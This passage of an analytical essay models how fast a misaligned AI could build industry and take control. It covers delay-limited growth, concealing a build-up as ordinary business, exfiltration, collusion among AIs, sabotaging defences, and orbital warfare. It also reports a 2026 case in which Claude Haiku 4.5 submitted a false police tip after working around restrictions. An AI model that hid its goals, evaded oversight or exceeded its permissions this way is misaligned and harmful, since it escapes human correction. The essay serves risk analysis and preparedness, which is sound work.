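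Poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the yearly growth rate by about 0.02, from a starting rate of 0.79. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Before counting delays, the economy would take about 17 or 18 months to double on nuclear power or on solar power and batteries, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. A misaligned AI might burn coal instead, because it might not care about the damage to the climate.

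### How a delay limits growth

A factory cannot help to build the next one until somebody has finished it. Let k be the amount of new equipment that each unit of working equipment makes in a year, and let L be the delay before new equipment starts working. The equipment that starts working today was made a time L ago, by the smaller stock K that existed then:

dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

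g = k × e^(−gL)

Faster growth makes the earlier stock smaller in comparison with the present one, so a more productive factory gains less than it would without the delay. Multiplying both sides by L × e^(gL) gives

gL × e^(gL) = kL

The Lambert function, written W, solves equations of this form. W(z) is the number w for which w × e^w equals z. For example, W(5) is about 1.33, because 1.33 × e^1.33 is about 5. The growth rate is therefore

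g = W(kL) / L

If k = 10, a factory makes equipment worth as much as itself about every five weeks. Without any delay, the stock would double in 25 days. With a delay of six months, kL is 5, g is 2.65 a year, and the stock doubles in 3.1 months. With the same delay, making the factory ten times as productive (k = 100) reduces the doubling time only to 44 days.

The table gives the doubling time for other values:

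| New equipment made per year | No delay | 1 month's delay | 6 months' delay | 2 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 8.3 months | 9.0 months | 11.8 months | 19.5 months |
| k = 10 | 25 days | 42 days | 3.1 months | 7.5 months |
| k = 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 44 days | 4.2 months |

A delay of a few months makes little difference to an economy that doubles once a year, but it largely determines the growth rate of one that would otherwise double every few days. With factory productivity of k = 10 and a six-month delay, shortening the delay to one month speeds up growth slightly more than making the factories ten times as productive.

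The growth rate keeps rising with k, though more and more slowly, so the delay does not set an absolute limit. Doubling every 18 days despite a six-month delay would require a k of about 14,000, which means a factory would have to make equipment worth as much as itself every 37 minutes.

An AI would do better to shorten the delay, and some of it is easy to shorten. The delay is the average time materials wait before they become useful. Binder puts it at about half the construction time, because builders add most materials gradually. A six-month delay means a factory takes a year to build, which is slower than the fastest projects today. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, with an average wait of two to three months. At k = 10, that would give a doubling time of about two months.

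Construction times could limit the acceleration Davidson and Hadshar describe, because experience makes products cheaper without necessarily making them quicker to build. Computer chips now do far more calculations per dollar, yet an advanced chip spends longer in the factory than a simpler one did twenty years ago. If construction times stopped falling, growth would continue to speed up only slightly, even if costs kept dropping.

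### Small machines, solar power and living things

An AI might shorten both construction and production by making everything smaller. An engineer replying to Binder gave the example of a machine shop. If a machine tool is a fifth the size in every dimension, its cutter moves only a fifth as far, so at the same speed it finishes each part in a fifth of the time. The part and the machine tool each have 1/125 of the mass, so the smaller tool produces its own weight in parts five times as fast.

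The engineer had estimated that a full-sized machine shop could copy itself in about a year. With round-the-clock work, cheaper equipment and machines five times smaller, the estimate fell to about five weeks. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not speed up in the same way. The small shop would also eventually have to build full-sized machines, because a tiny excavator or power line is of limited use in a war. It could copy itself first and build the large machines later, but this would take some extra time.

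The machines would need power, whatever their size. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought Davidson and Hadshar had underestimated the shortest possible doubling time for factories that run on solar panels. Large solar installations today take roughly a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, and a purely solar economy could not grow much faster than its energy payback time allows.

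Much of that energy goes into making the panels last for decades. Binder designed a system to last one year, with panels of thin plastic sheets that robots would unroll on the ground. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Once he included the factories and the delays in building them, this design's fastest possible doubling time was 16 days. His other designs took between 9 and 23 days, and slow transport could stretch the doubling time to about a month. Binder's analysis was the only public example Epoch AI could think of when it called for such calculations.

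These limits apply to the power supply. The rest of industry could easily be slower, because robots and chips need many more production steps than a plastic sheet. The design also relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Still, the design makes it doubtful that solar power itself prevents an economy from doubling within weeks.

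Some living things already double faster than that on sunlight. MIRI cites algae, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days. Unlike rats, both make their own food. But an economy also needs strong materials, electricity and ways to move both over long distances, and algae provide none of these. An AI could use fast-growing organisms to make chemicals or perhaps parts for its first tiny machines. It would still need a way to turn algae into power stations or weapons, which could take much longer than growing the algae.

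### From faster growth to dominance

Suppose an AI controls 1% as much industry as its main rival. For American manufacturing in 2022, 1% was about $54 billion of equipment and buildings. If the rival's industry does not grow, the AI must grow its own a hundredfold to catch up, which takes 6.6 doublings.

A head start works differently. If two industries begin at the same size and grow at the same rate, but one begins two years earlier, it will be ahead by a constant factor. The table gives both results:

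| Doubling time | From 1% to parity with a rival that does not grow | Lead from a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 7.8 years | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 4 times |
| 9 months | 5.0 years | 6.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 16 times |
| 3.1 months | 1.7 years | about 200 times |

Binder uses the fourfold lead to illustrate how much military power a country could gain by automating early. But his figures for the transition imply a smaller lead at first. With half of output invested and a six-month delay, the leader would have four times its original electricity supply after 6.6 years. A follower that started two years later would have a little more than twice its original supply by then, so the lead would be less than twofold.

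The rival's growth matters just as much when an AI starts small. If the AI's industry starts at 1% of the rival's size and doubles every year, it would catch up in 6.6 years if the rival didn't grow, but would need 13 years if the rival doubled every two years. If both doubled every year, the AI would never catch up. A two-year head start would raise it from 1% to 4% of the rival's size, and it would stay there.

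A lead can widen if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that this may happen once machines provide the labour, because more output would buy more workers and better technology. Suppose one country has 60% of the world economy, the rest has 40%, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the rest has grown two and a half times, and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

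The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade and grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. If the leader cut itself off from trade, it would lose output at first, because no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, but the leader keeps its share and can recover quickly if its economy is doubling every year.

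Davidson is least sure what would happen if other countries copied the leader's technology. For example, American AI companies could earn a lot by directing workers in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

A misaligned AI might find that easier than a country full of competing companies. In a reply to Davidson, one reader argues that leaks would also become rarer once AI did the research, because few or no people would know the important secrets. The reader thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

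Davidson also considers a single company. If it had $1 trillion of physical equipment, that equipment would have to double almost nine times to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. To do so in nine months, before a competitor caught up with its AI, the company would have to double its equipment about once a month. He initially thought this unlikely, but later found it more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved itself far beyond human level. In the delay equation, monthly doubling with an average delay of two months requires k to be about 33, so each factory would have to make its own worth of equipment every 11 days.

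In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, which might be enough to win militarily. In recent history, output has doubled about every 30 years, and weapons have improved a great deal in that time. But Binder's economy doubles without inventing anything, so a country that grew that way would have twice as many tanks but no better ones.

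More weapons do not always bring a quick victory either. In 1941 the American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's, but their war still lasted almost four years. Nuclear weapons make economic size even less important. The United States produces roughly a thousand times as much as North Korea, but an invasion would risk the loss of several cities. To overcome such a threat, an AI would need to find and destroy the missiles or intercept nearly all of them. An enormous industry could build the sensors and interceptors, but somebody would first have to design and test them.

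Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility of other countries using force to stop the leader. Their best opportunity would come in the first few years, when the new industry was still small and depended on a limited number of power lines and factories. They might not take it, since no government went to war to stop China from overtaking the United States in manufacturing around 2010. An AI that had openly turned against people would be a more likely target, so it would have a strong reason to let its industry grow under the name of an ordinary company or an ally.

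## Whether people would notice and use the delay

If a misaligned AI needs three more years of building before it can take control, people have at most three years to notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Any time that passes before they notice is lost, so a slow takeover that looks like ordinary economic growth may leave them no more time to respond than a fast one.

### The time people need

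Let T be the time from the start of the AI's build-up until it can defeat any attempt to stop it. Let N be the time until people recognise the danger, D the time they then take to decide, and A the time they take to act. The delay protects them if

N + D + A < T

T may end well before the AI has finished building. T may also shrink once people start to respond, because an AI that sees them preparing can attack early with whatever it has.

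Suppose an AI needs 36 months to build robots and the factories that supply them, and governments need 12 months to agree on a response and another six to carry it out. In one version, unknown buyers start putting up robot factories in several countries, turn inspectors away and cannot explain who the robots are for. Intelligence agencies recognise the danger after three months. The governments finish responding in month 21, 15 months before the AI would finish building. If the AI could defend its factories by month 24, the governments would still finish three months before then.

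In the other version, a well-known company owns identical factories. It sells robots to ordinary customers and wins a contract to supply the army. The AI that runs its operations does what everyone asks, and inspectors find exactly what the company's accounts describe. The first clear sign of trouble comes when the robots disobey an order, four days before the AI secures control.

| | Suspicious build-up | Ordinary business |
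|---|---|---|
| People recognise the danger | Month 3 | Four days before the end of month 36 |
| Governments finish responding | Month 21 | About month 54 |
| Result | 15 months early | About 18 months late |
| Visible conflict | None, if the response works | Four days |

With these response times, a warning has to come in the first 18 months. If the AI's industry doubled every six months, it would be an eighth of its final size at month 18, so governments would have to act while it still looked modest. Cutting the response from 18 months to three would move the deadline for a warning to month 33, when the industry would have reached about 70% of its final size. But with four days' warning, even a three-month response would be too slow. A response would have to be ready beforehand, and someone would need the authority to start it at once.

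### How three scenarios spend their time

Several researchers have written takeover stories detailed enough to compare. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and people lose control in the one called "race". The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI named Sable.

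| Scenario | When the AI turns against people | What it needs built first | Who builds it | How long open conflict lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | In 2027, secretly; it attacks in mid-2030 | Robot factories | American and Chinese companies, with human workers and then robots | Hours for most people, followed by a hunt for survivors |
| Clymer | During training, secretly | Biological weapons and small hidden bases | People it recruits, and later robots | Weeks to months |
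| Yudkowsky and Soares | Before its release, secretly | A virus, then robots to replace sick workers | People who do not know its purpose | None that people recognise as a conflict with an AI |

All three AIs turn against people long before anyone can see a conflict. People also do much of the building, either for pay or because they have been deceived. The stories differ more in how the human response fails. In *AI 2027*, the developer quickly finds signs in 2027 that its best AI is misaligned, but carries on because it fears losing to China. In the book, people never work out who their enemy is. In Clymer's story, they learn that they are under attack, but only after a war and epidemics have left them little ability to respond.

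The build-up in *AI 2027* is close to the ordinary-business example. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 how such a build-up might start. A rich company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. It would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones under the AI's direction. He expects the effort to go about five times as fast as American mobilisation in the Second World War. Everyone would see the build-up, and many governments would probably want one of their own.

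Stories are weak evidence of how long a real conflict would last. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a discussion with one of the scenario's critics, Kokotajlo said that real events would probably be much messier than his team's ending, which they had to keep simple and short. The outcomes of all three stories also depend mostly on the assumption that the AI can hide its goals for as long as it needs to.

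That assumption becomes less plausible the longer the build-up takes. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, pointed out in the same discussion that the AI would have to keep people from discovering a reliable way to test its goals. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that the need to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people. So a physical delay can help even when the factories look harmless, because it gives researchers more time to learn how to examine the AI that runs them.

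### Two months to notice a false police tip

A small incident in 2026 gives some idea of how long it can take to notice what an AI has done. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

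Anthropic described a series of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Two months is only about 6% of a three-year build-up, and a single false tip is much easier to overlook than a chain of factories. But the company was watching its own model, and probably no one else would be much better placed to notice. A two-month lag in noticing would matter most if the important step were as small as the false tip, such as an AI copying itself to a computer outside the company. The copy would then have had two months to prepare by the time anyone found out.

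### Two warnings from November 2026

People also need time to prepare before a build-up begins, and two forecasts from November 2026 suggest that they may have little. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

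Its main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, putting this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Other measures have lagged behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that its quantitative predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and a July update raised that figure to about 75%.

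The update forecasts what AI will be able to do, not when an AI might take control. Even if it is right about 2027, the robots and factories in the race ending would still have to be built afterwards.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation very close to decisive control, in which AI systems run the world and even the American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

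A week later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. He also doubted that companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

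A year is too short to build a robot army from today's industry, so a takeover within that time would have to rely mostly on what already exists. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the route Christiano has in mind. A rogue group of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself out, takes over internet infrastructure with billions of copies, and then overthrows the American government. None of these steps requires building a new factory, though the objections about captured weapons, coups and lasting control apply to the last step.

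Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its work. He estimates that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If that takes a year and superintelligence also arrives in a year, developers have no time to deliberate before starting the repairs.

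Other forecasters expect more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But the two agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even 20% is high enough to require a plan.

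### Whether slow robotics would leave enough time

If robots improve much more slowly than software, an AI may be very intelligent for years before it has many machines to command. *Against racing to AGI* uses this to doubt that a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance. It considers the view, based on a historical analysis by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. If robotics keeps improving slowly, AI may not speed up manufacturing enough to give anyone a decisive lead, at least in the short term.

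The paper suggests this tentatively, in a discussion of competing states. Rival states watch each other's weapons factories and build their own in response. A misaligned AI inside one of those factories might face no such competition, because its owners would think they controlled its robots. Slow robotics would then postpone the takeover without anyone using the extra time. The delay would be more useful if it kept armies and power companies dependent on human staff, who could still refuse orders when the AI revealed its aims.

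Rivals might also interfere without knowing that the AI was misaligned. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that a country afraid of falling behind would steal its competitor's models, sabotage its data centres or even attack them with missiles. Sabotage aimed at the competitor could also delay the AI. Theft could make matters worse, because a stolen copy would probably have the same goals as the original, and the thief might put it to work in a second country.

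### Deciding and acting

Governments can notice a build-up and still respond slowly. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the peace treaty of 1919 had forbidden. Britain and France declared war four and a half years later. They spent part of that time rearming, but Germany was rearming too.

A warning about AI may be harder to act on because the danger is less familiar. Steckler (2026) says in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that a rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, and that policymakers and national security professionals are likely to dismiss such stories. If an AI did attempt this and officials dismissed the warnings, they would lose much of the available time. He recommends working on poorly controlled AI in armed forces and other present dangers, since many of the same safeguards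 would help against a takeover. Governments could adopt those safeguards without first agreeing on whether a takeover is likely.

Developers could decide faster than governments, because there are fewer of them. According to Constantin, Christiano admitted that few people share his view but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

Some responses are quick once people decide to act. Staff can cut the power to a data centre within minutes, although it may keep running for a day or more unless they also stop the backup generators. People can shut down networks nearly as fast. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect, and almost all did within an hour. One provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for several more days, and the government restored service to the others' customers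 after five days.

Disconnecting one country does nothing about copies of the AI in another. Reconnecting safely takes longer than disconnecting, because someone has to check that the machines are clean. Repairs after CrowdStrike's faulty update took about ten days, even though everyone knew which file had caused the problem. If an AI had hidden in unexamined software, engineers might not know what to look for.

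People who switch off an AI system also have to manage without it. An office can do so for a week, but an army that depended on AI for supplies, communications and repairs would need months or years to retrain people and restore older equipment. This dependence would grow throughout a build-up that looked like ordinary business, so responding would become slower and more expensive as the time left to respond shrank.

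### Whether defences would improve too

If people may notice too late, defences that work without a warning would help. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar argument in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo reposted with comments. Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that AI advances as quickly as it does in the scenario, but he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change.

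Buterin begins with the attack in the race ending, in which a dozen engineered diseases spread quietly through major cities and kill most people within hours. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which would be enough to stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Multiplying the three factors assumes that nearly everyone has all three defences and that their effects don't overlap.

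Buterin argues that physical delays affect defenders as well as attackers. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he says, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He also expects software to become much safer once developers can use AI to find flaws before release, and he wants people to have their own AI systems to help them resist manipulation. He thinks defences do not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

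Buterin says this would work only if local authorities, and not the leading AI, ran physical security. The AI would also have to be unable to disable every other country's defences at once, or to persuade people that they need none.

Kokotajlo doubts these conditions would hold. He expects the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business, leaving no trustworthy AI of similar strength to build the filters. Another commenter added that if the misaligned AIs were designing all the defensive technology, they could make poor versions of anything that threatened their plans. Kokotajlo also thinks surviving the first attack is not enough. For example, France might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

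Yudkowsky objected that defences do not usually arrive first. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He also noted that Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences against the next pandemic. His objection is fair against anyone who expects the market to supply defences automatically, but Buterin was arguing that people should deliberately fund them.

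Tom Davidson was more optimistic than Kokotajlo about catching an AI that held back. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any good idea the AI had missed as evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list ten good ways to keep OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power. He expected that OpenAI would be pursuing few or none of them, but that nothing would come of the list. Similarly, some employees might conclude that their AI was hostile but fail to convince enough of their colleagues. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

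They also disagreed about how large a lead is safe. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, and thinks the extra work of making it trustworthy would take a company more than three months. Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems fine if both the takeover and the defences depend on equipment that takes years to roll out. His point is sound as long as the follower can still buy chips, use factories and install its defences. If the leader already controls those, catching up in software would not help much.

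Several strong AIs would not necessarily keep one another in check. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion, warned that if they were all misaligned, they might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might instead expose the others in return for a reward, since people can make legally enforceable promises. Finnveden agreed that such offers were worth making, but he thought people were unlikely to offer a large enough share of future resources and doubted that people could always tell which AI was lying. Air filters would be useful whether or not the AIs cooperated, provided people had installed them in time and no misaligned AI had designed them.

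## How orbits and launch rates pace a war in space

An AI at war with people would have good reasons to fight in space. Armies rely on satellites for navigation, communication and missile warning, so losing them would weaken an army on the ground. A missile defence in orbit might also stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The delays in such a war are unusually easy to calculate, because a spacecraft with its engine off follows a path set almost entirely by gravity.

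### Orbits, planes and fuel

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. In *The Physics of Space War*, Reesman and Wilson (2020), who work at the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, explain that a satellite's altitude determines its speed. In a circular orbit the speed is

v = √(μ / r)

where r is the distance from the Earth's centre and μ, which measures the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². A satellite 500 km up has an r of 6,878 km, so it moves at 7.6 km/s and circles the Earth in 95 minutes. At 35,786 km the speed falls to 3.1 km/s and a circuit takes a day. A satellite at that height above the equator stays over the same spot, in a geostationary orbit.

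If a satellite speeds up to catch a target ahead of it in the same orbit, it climbs, takes longer to go round and falls further behind. To catch up, it has to brake, which drops it into a lower orbit that takes less time to complete.

Changing direction is harder still. Every orbit lies in a flat plane through the Earth's centre, and moving to another plane takes a lot of fuel. Engineers measure the cost as delta-v, the total change of speed a manoeuvre requires. Turning a circular orbit through an angle θ takes

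Δv = 2v × sin(θ/2)

At an altitude of 500 km, turning a satellite's orbital plane by 10 degrees requires a velocity change of 1.3 km/s. Turning it by 60 degrees requires 7.6 km/s, as much as the satellite's orbital speed. According to Reesman and Wilson, a satellite the size of a shoebox can change its velocity by a total of at most about 0.1 km/s over its lifetime, and manoeuvres above about 4 km/s need a separate rocket or a detachable fuel module. In 2018 a rocket left a geostationary satellite in a plane 17 degrees off the intended one, and correcting the error used about 40% of the satellite's lifetime manoeuvring capacity.

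An operator who can wait can change some satellites' orbital planes using little fuel. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings tilted orbits around the planet's axis, lower ones faster than higher ones. The planes of two satellites in orbits tilted at 53 degrees, one at 350 km and the other at 550 km, drift apart by about half a degree a day. They would take about six months to move 90 degrees apart.

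### Getting close to a target

Even in the right plane and at the right height, an attacker may be on the opposite side of the Earth from its target. It can move into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, and let the target catch up. If each orbit takes 16 minutes longer than the target's, the attacker falls back half an orbit in three orbits, or about five and a half hours. Reesman and Wilson give four hours as the quickest time, with a larger burn. Catching up from behind takes at least 18 hours, because the attacker must use a lower, faster orbit and would burn up in the atmosphere if it went too low. In geostationary orbit, moving to the opposite side of the Earth can take several days even with large burns.

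An attacker that only wants a collision does not have to match its target's orbital plane. Two orbits at the same height but in different planes cross at two points, and a small adjustment can bring both satellites to one of those points at the same moment. The timing has to be precise, because at 7.6 km/s a satellite that arrives a tenth of a second late is 760 metres out of place.

Reesman and Wilson expect operators to spend days or weeks, and sometimes months, moving a weapon into position. The target may then dodge, though dodging uses fuel and often interrupts its work. In a later essay, *Physics Gets a Vote* (2021), Reesman and Wilson responded to the analyst Jeff Becker, who had argued that spacecraft able to manoeuvre freely would arrive sooner than people think. They argued that a real conflict would be slow and that armed forces would have to place their weapons in advance.

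An AI could also move satellites into position long before a war. A satellite that already shares its target's orbital plane and regularly passes within 100 km of it may look harmless, yet it needs only a small burn to attack. *Embracing orbital warfare* (Elefteriu, 2026) argues that orbital warfare has already begun in the sense that states use satellites to spy, threaten and gain good positions for a possible fight. The weeks of manoeuvring help the defender only if somebody recognises their purpose.

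Refuelling in orbit would allow more manoeuvres. American specialists at a 2025 workshop wanted manoeuvrable military spacecraft and the means to refuel them (Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues, *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition*). An essay from the Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024) questions whether frequent manoeuvring is feasible given orbital physics. More fuel would let a satellite make large burns, but it would still have to wait for the right point in its orbit to begin one.

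### Travel times, and what more fuel buys

The cheapest path between two circular orbits is usually a Hohmann transfer, half of an ellipse that touches both. The trip takes

t = π × √(a³ / μ)

where a is the average of the two orbits' distances from the Earth's centre. From 500 km up to geostationary orbit, a is (6,878 + 42,164) / 2, or 24,521 km, and the trip takes about 19,100 seconds, or 5.3 hours. For the Moon, 384,400 km away, a is about 195,600 km and the trip takes five days. The Apollo astronauts used slightly more fuel and got there in about three.

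A spacecraft bound for Mars takes 259 days to get there, following half of an ellipse around the Sun. A full circuit of the ellipse takes a^1.5 years, where a is the average of the Earth's and Mars's distances from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so a is 1.262 and a full circuit takes 1.418 years.

Mars also has to be in the right place when the spacecraft arrives. The Earth goes round the Sun in one year and Mars in 1.881 years, so the Earth gains a full lap on Mars every 1 / (1 − 1/1.881) years. The launch date that needs the least fuel therefore comes about every 26 months. A powerful rocket can leave some weeks before or after it, but the fuel needed rises steeply.

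More fuel shortens all of these journeys, at very different prices. The table treats the orbits as circular and in one plane, starts from 500 km up, and leaves out braking on arrival:

| Destination | Departure burn | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit, cheapest path | 2.37 km/s | 5.3 hours |
| Geostationary orbit, faster | 3.15 km/s | 2.2 hours |
| Moon, cheapest path | 3.06 km/s | 5.0 days |
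| Moon, faster | 3.15 km/s | 2.1 days |
| Mars, cheapest path | 3.55 km/s | 259 days |
| Mars, faster | 4.10 km/s | 137 days |
| Mars, much faster | 8.76 km/s | 70 days |

A burn only 3% larger more than halves the time to the Moon. A little extra fuel also makes the trip to Mars much shorter, but cutting it to 70 days takes far more, because a rocket has to carry the fuel that it will burn later. The ratio of the rocket's mass before a burn to its mass afterwards is e^(Δv/u), where u is the speed of the exhaust. With a good chemical engine (u of about 3.6 km/s), every tonne sent to Mars needs 1.7 tonnes of fuel on the path that uses the least, and more than ten tonnes on the 70-day path.

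A spacecraft that has to stay in its destination orbit needs a second burn when it arrives. Reaching geostationary orbit and staying there takes a total velocity change of 3.8 km/s on the path that uses the least fuel, but about 7.3 km/s on the two-hour path. An attacker on a collision course can skip the second burn.

### Attacks that take minutes or less

Missiles launched from the ground avoid most of this preparation. Reesman and Wilson estimate that one can reach a satellite in low orbit in under ten minutes and a geostationary one in under five hours. The missile can stay in storage until its target passes within range, and the target's operators have little time to react.

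Radio signals and laser beams reach geostationary orbit in about 0.12 seconds. A jammer drowns out a satellite's signals with noise, and a laser can blind its cameras temporarily or damage them permanently. Reesman and Wilson compare a physical attack to a sniper's shot and these methods to a machine gun, because one jammer or laser can attack many satellites in quick succession.

Distance does protect satellites from jamming and dazzling, since a beam weakens with the square of the distance. A signal from the ground is about 5,000 times weaker at geostationary height than at 500 km. The Hoover Institution's *Space Power* describes high satellites as much harder to jam or dazzle. SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access from low orbit. *Space Power* considers each one fairly easy to jam, but says the whole network is hard to disrupt because it has so many satellites.

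The distance to a satellite doesn't delay hackers who attack its ground equipment. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disrupted Viasat's satellite network there. The Hoover Institution says the network was working again within three days, though Viasat had to send out tens of thousands of replacement modems. An AI could prepare a similar attack in advance and carry it out within minutes. But engineers can often undo a hack, and jamming lasts only while the jammer transmits.

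An AI could therefore disrupt satellites far more quickly than it could put up its own, for which it would need rockets.

### How many rockets fly

There were 324 orbital launch attempts in 2025, up 25% from 259 in 2024 (Foust 2026, *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*). BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* attributes 193 of them to American companies. It also estimates that SpaceX launched 85% of all spacecraft that year, and that the spacecraft launched worldwide had a combined mass of about 2,700 tonnes.

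The next table combines launches in 2025, from Starburst's *Global orbital launches hit record high in 2025* and BryceTech, with a count to about mid-May 2026 from Behind the Black's *Two overnight launches from SpaceX and China* (2026):

| | 2025 | 2026 to about mid-May |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Falcon 9 only in 2025) | 165 | 56 |
| China | 92 | 25 |
| Russia | 17 | 8 |

China's total for 2026 may be higher than this suggests, because it made almost a third of its 2025 launches after mid-October. SpaceX's rate seems to have levelled off. OutRocket's *Who launches rockets, in numbers* lists 124 launches by the busiest provider, evidently SpaceX, from January to October 2026, a rate of about 150 a year. Starburst expected Falcon 9 launches to peak as SpaceX moved to Starship, its much larger rocket.

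Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites of a new type. On its next flight, in November, it released another 26, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning spacecraft for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). SpaceX wants to reuse both halves of the rocket, but it did not recover the lower half, the booster, on that flight because a fuel-system alarm diverted it to the sea, according to Boyle's *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026). SpaceX is also preparing launch sites in Florida and Louisiana.

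SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, told investors in August that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within about a year (Wall 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists three Starship launches in 2026 before the November one. The last two were 46 days apart, a rate of eight a year. Going from eight a year to 365 takes five and a half doublings, so the rate would have to double about every seven weeks to meet Musk's date. SpaceX's Falcon launches rose from about 26 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling roughly every 22 months. At that pace, Starship would need about ten years to reach daily flights. Its launch rate could well grow faster than Falcon 9's did, since SpaceX now has more money and experience, but doubling every seven weeks would be extraordinary.

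### Launching at short notice

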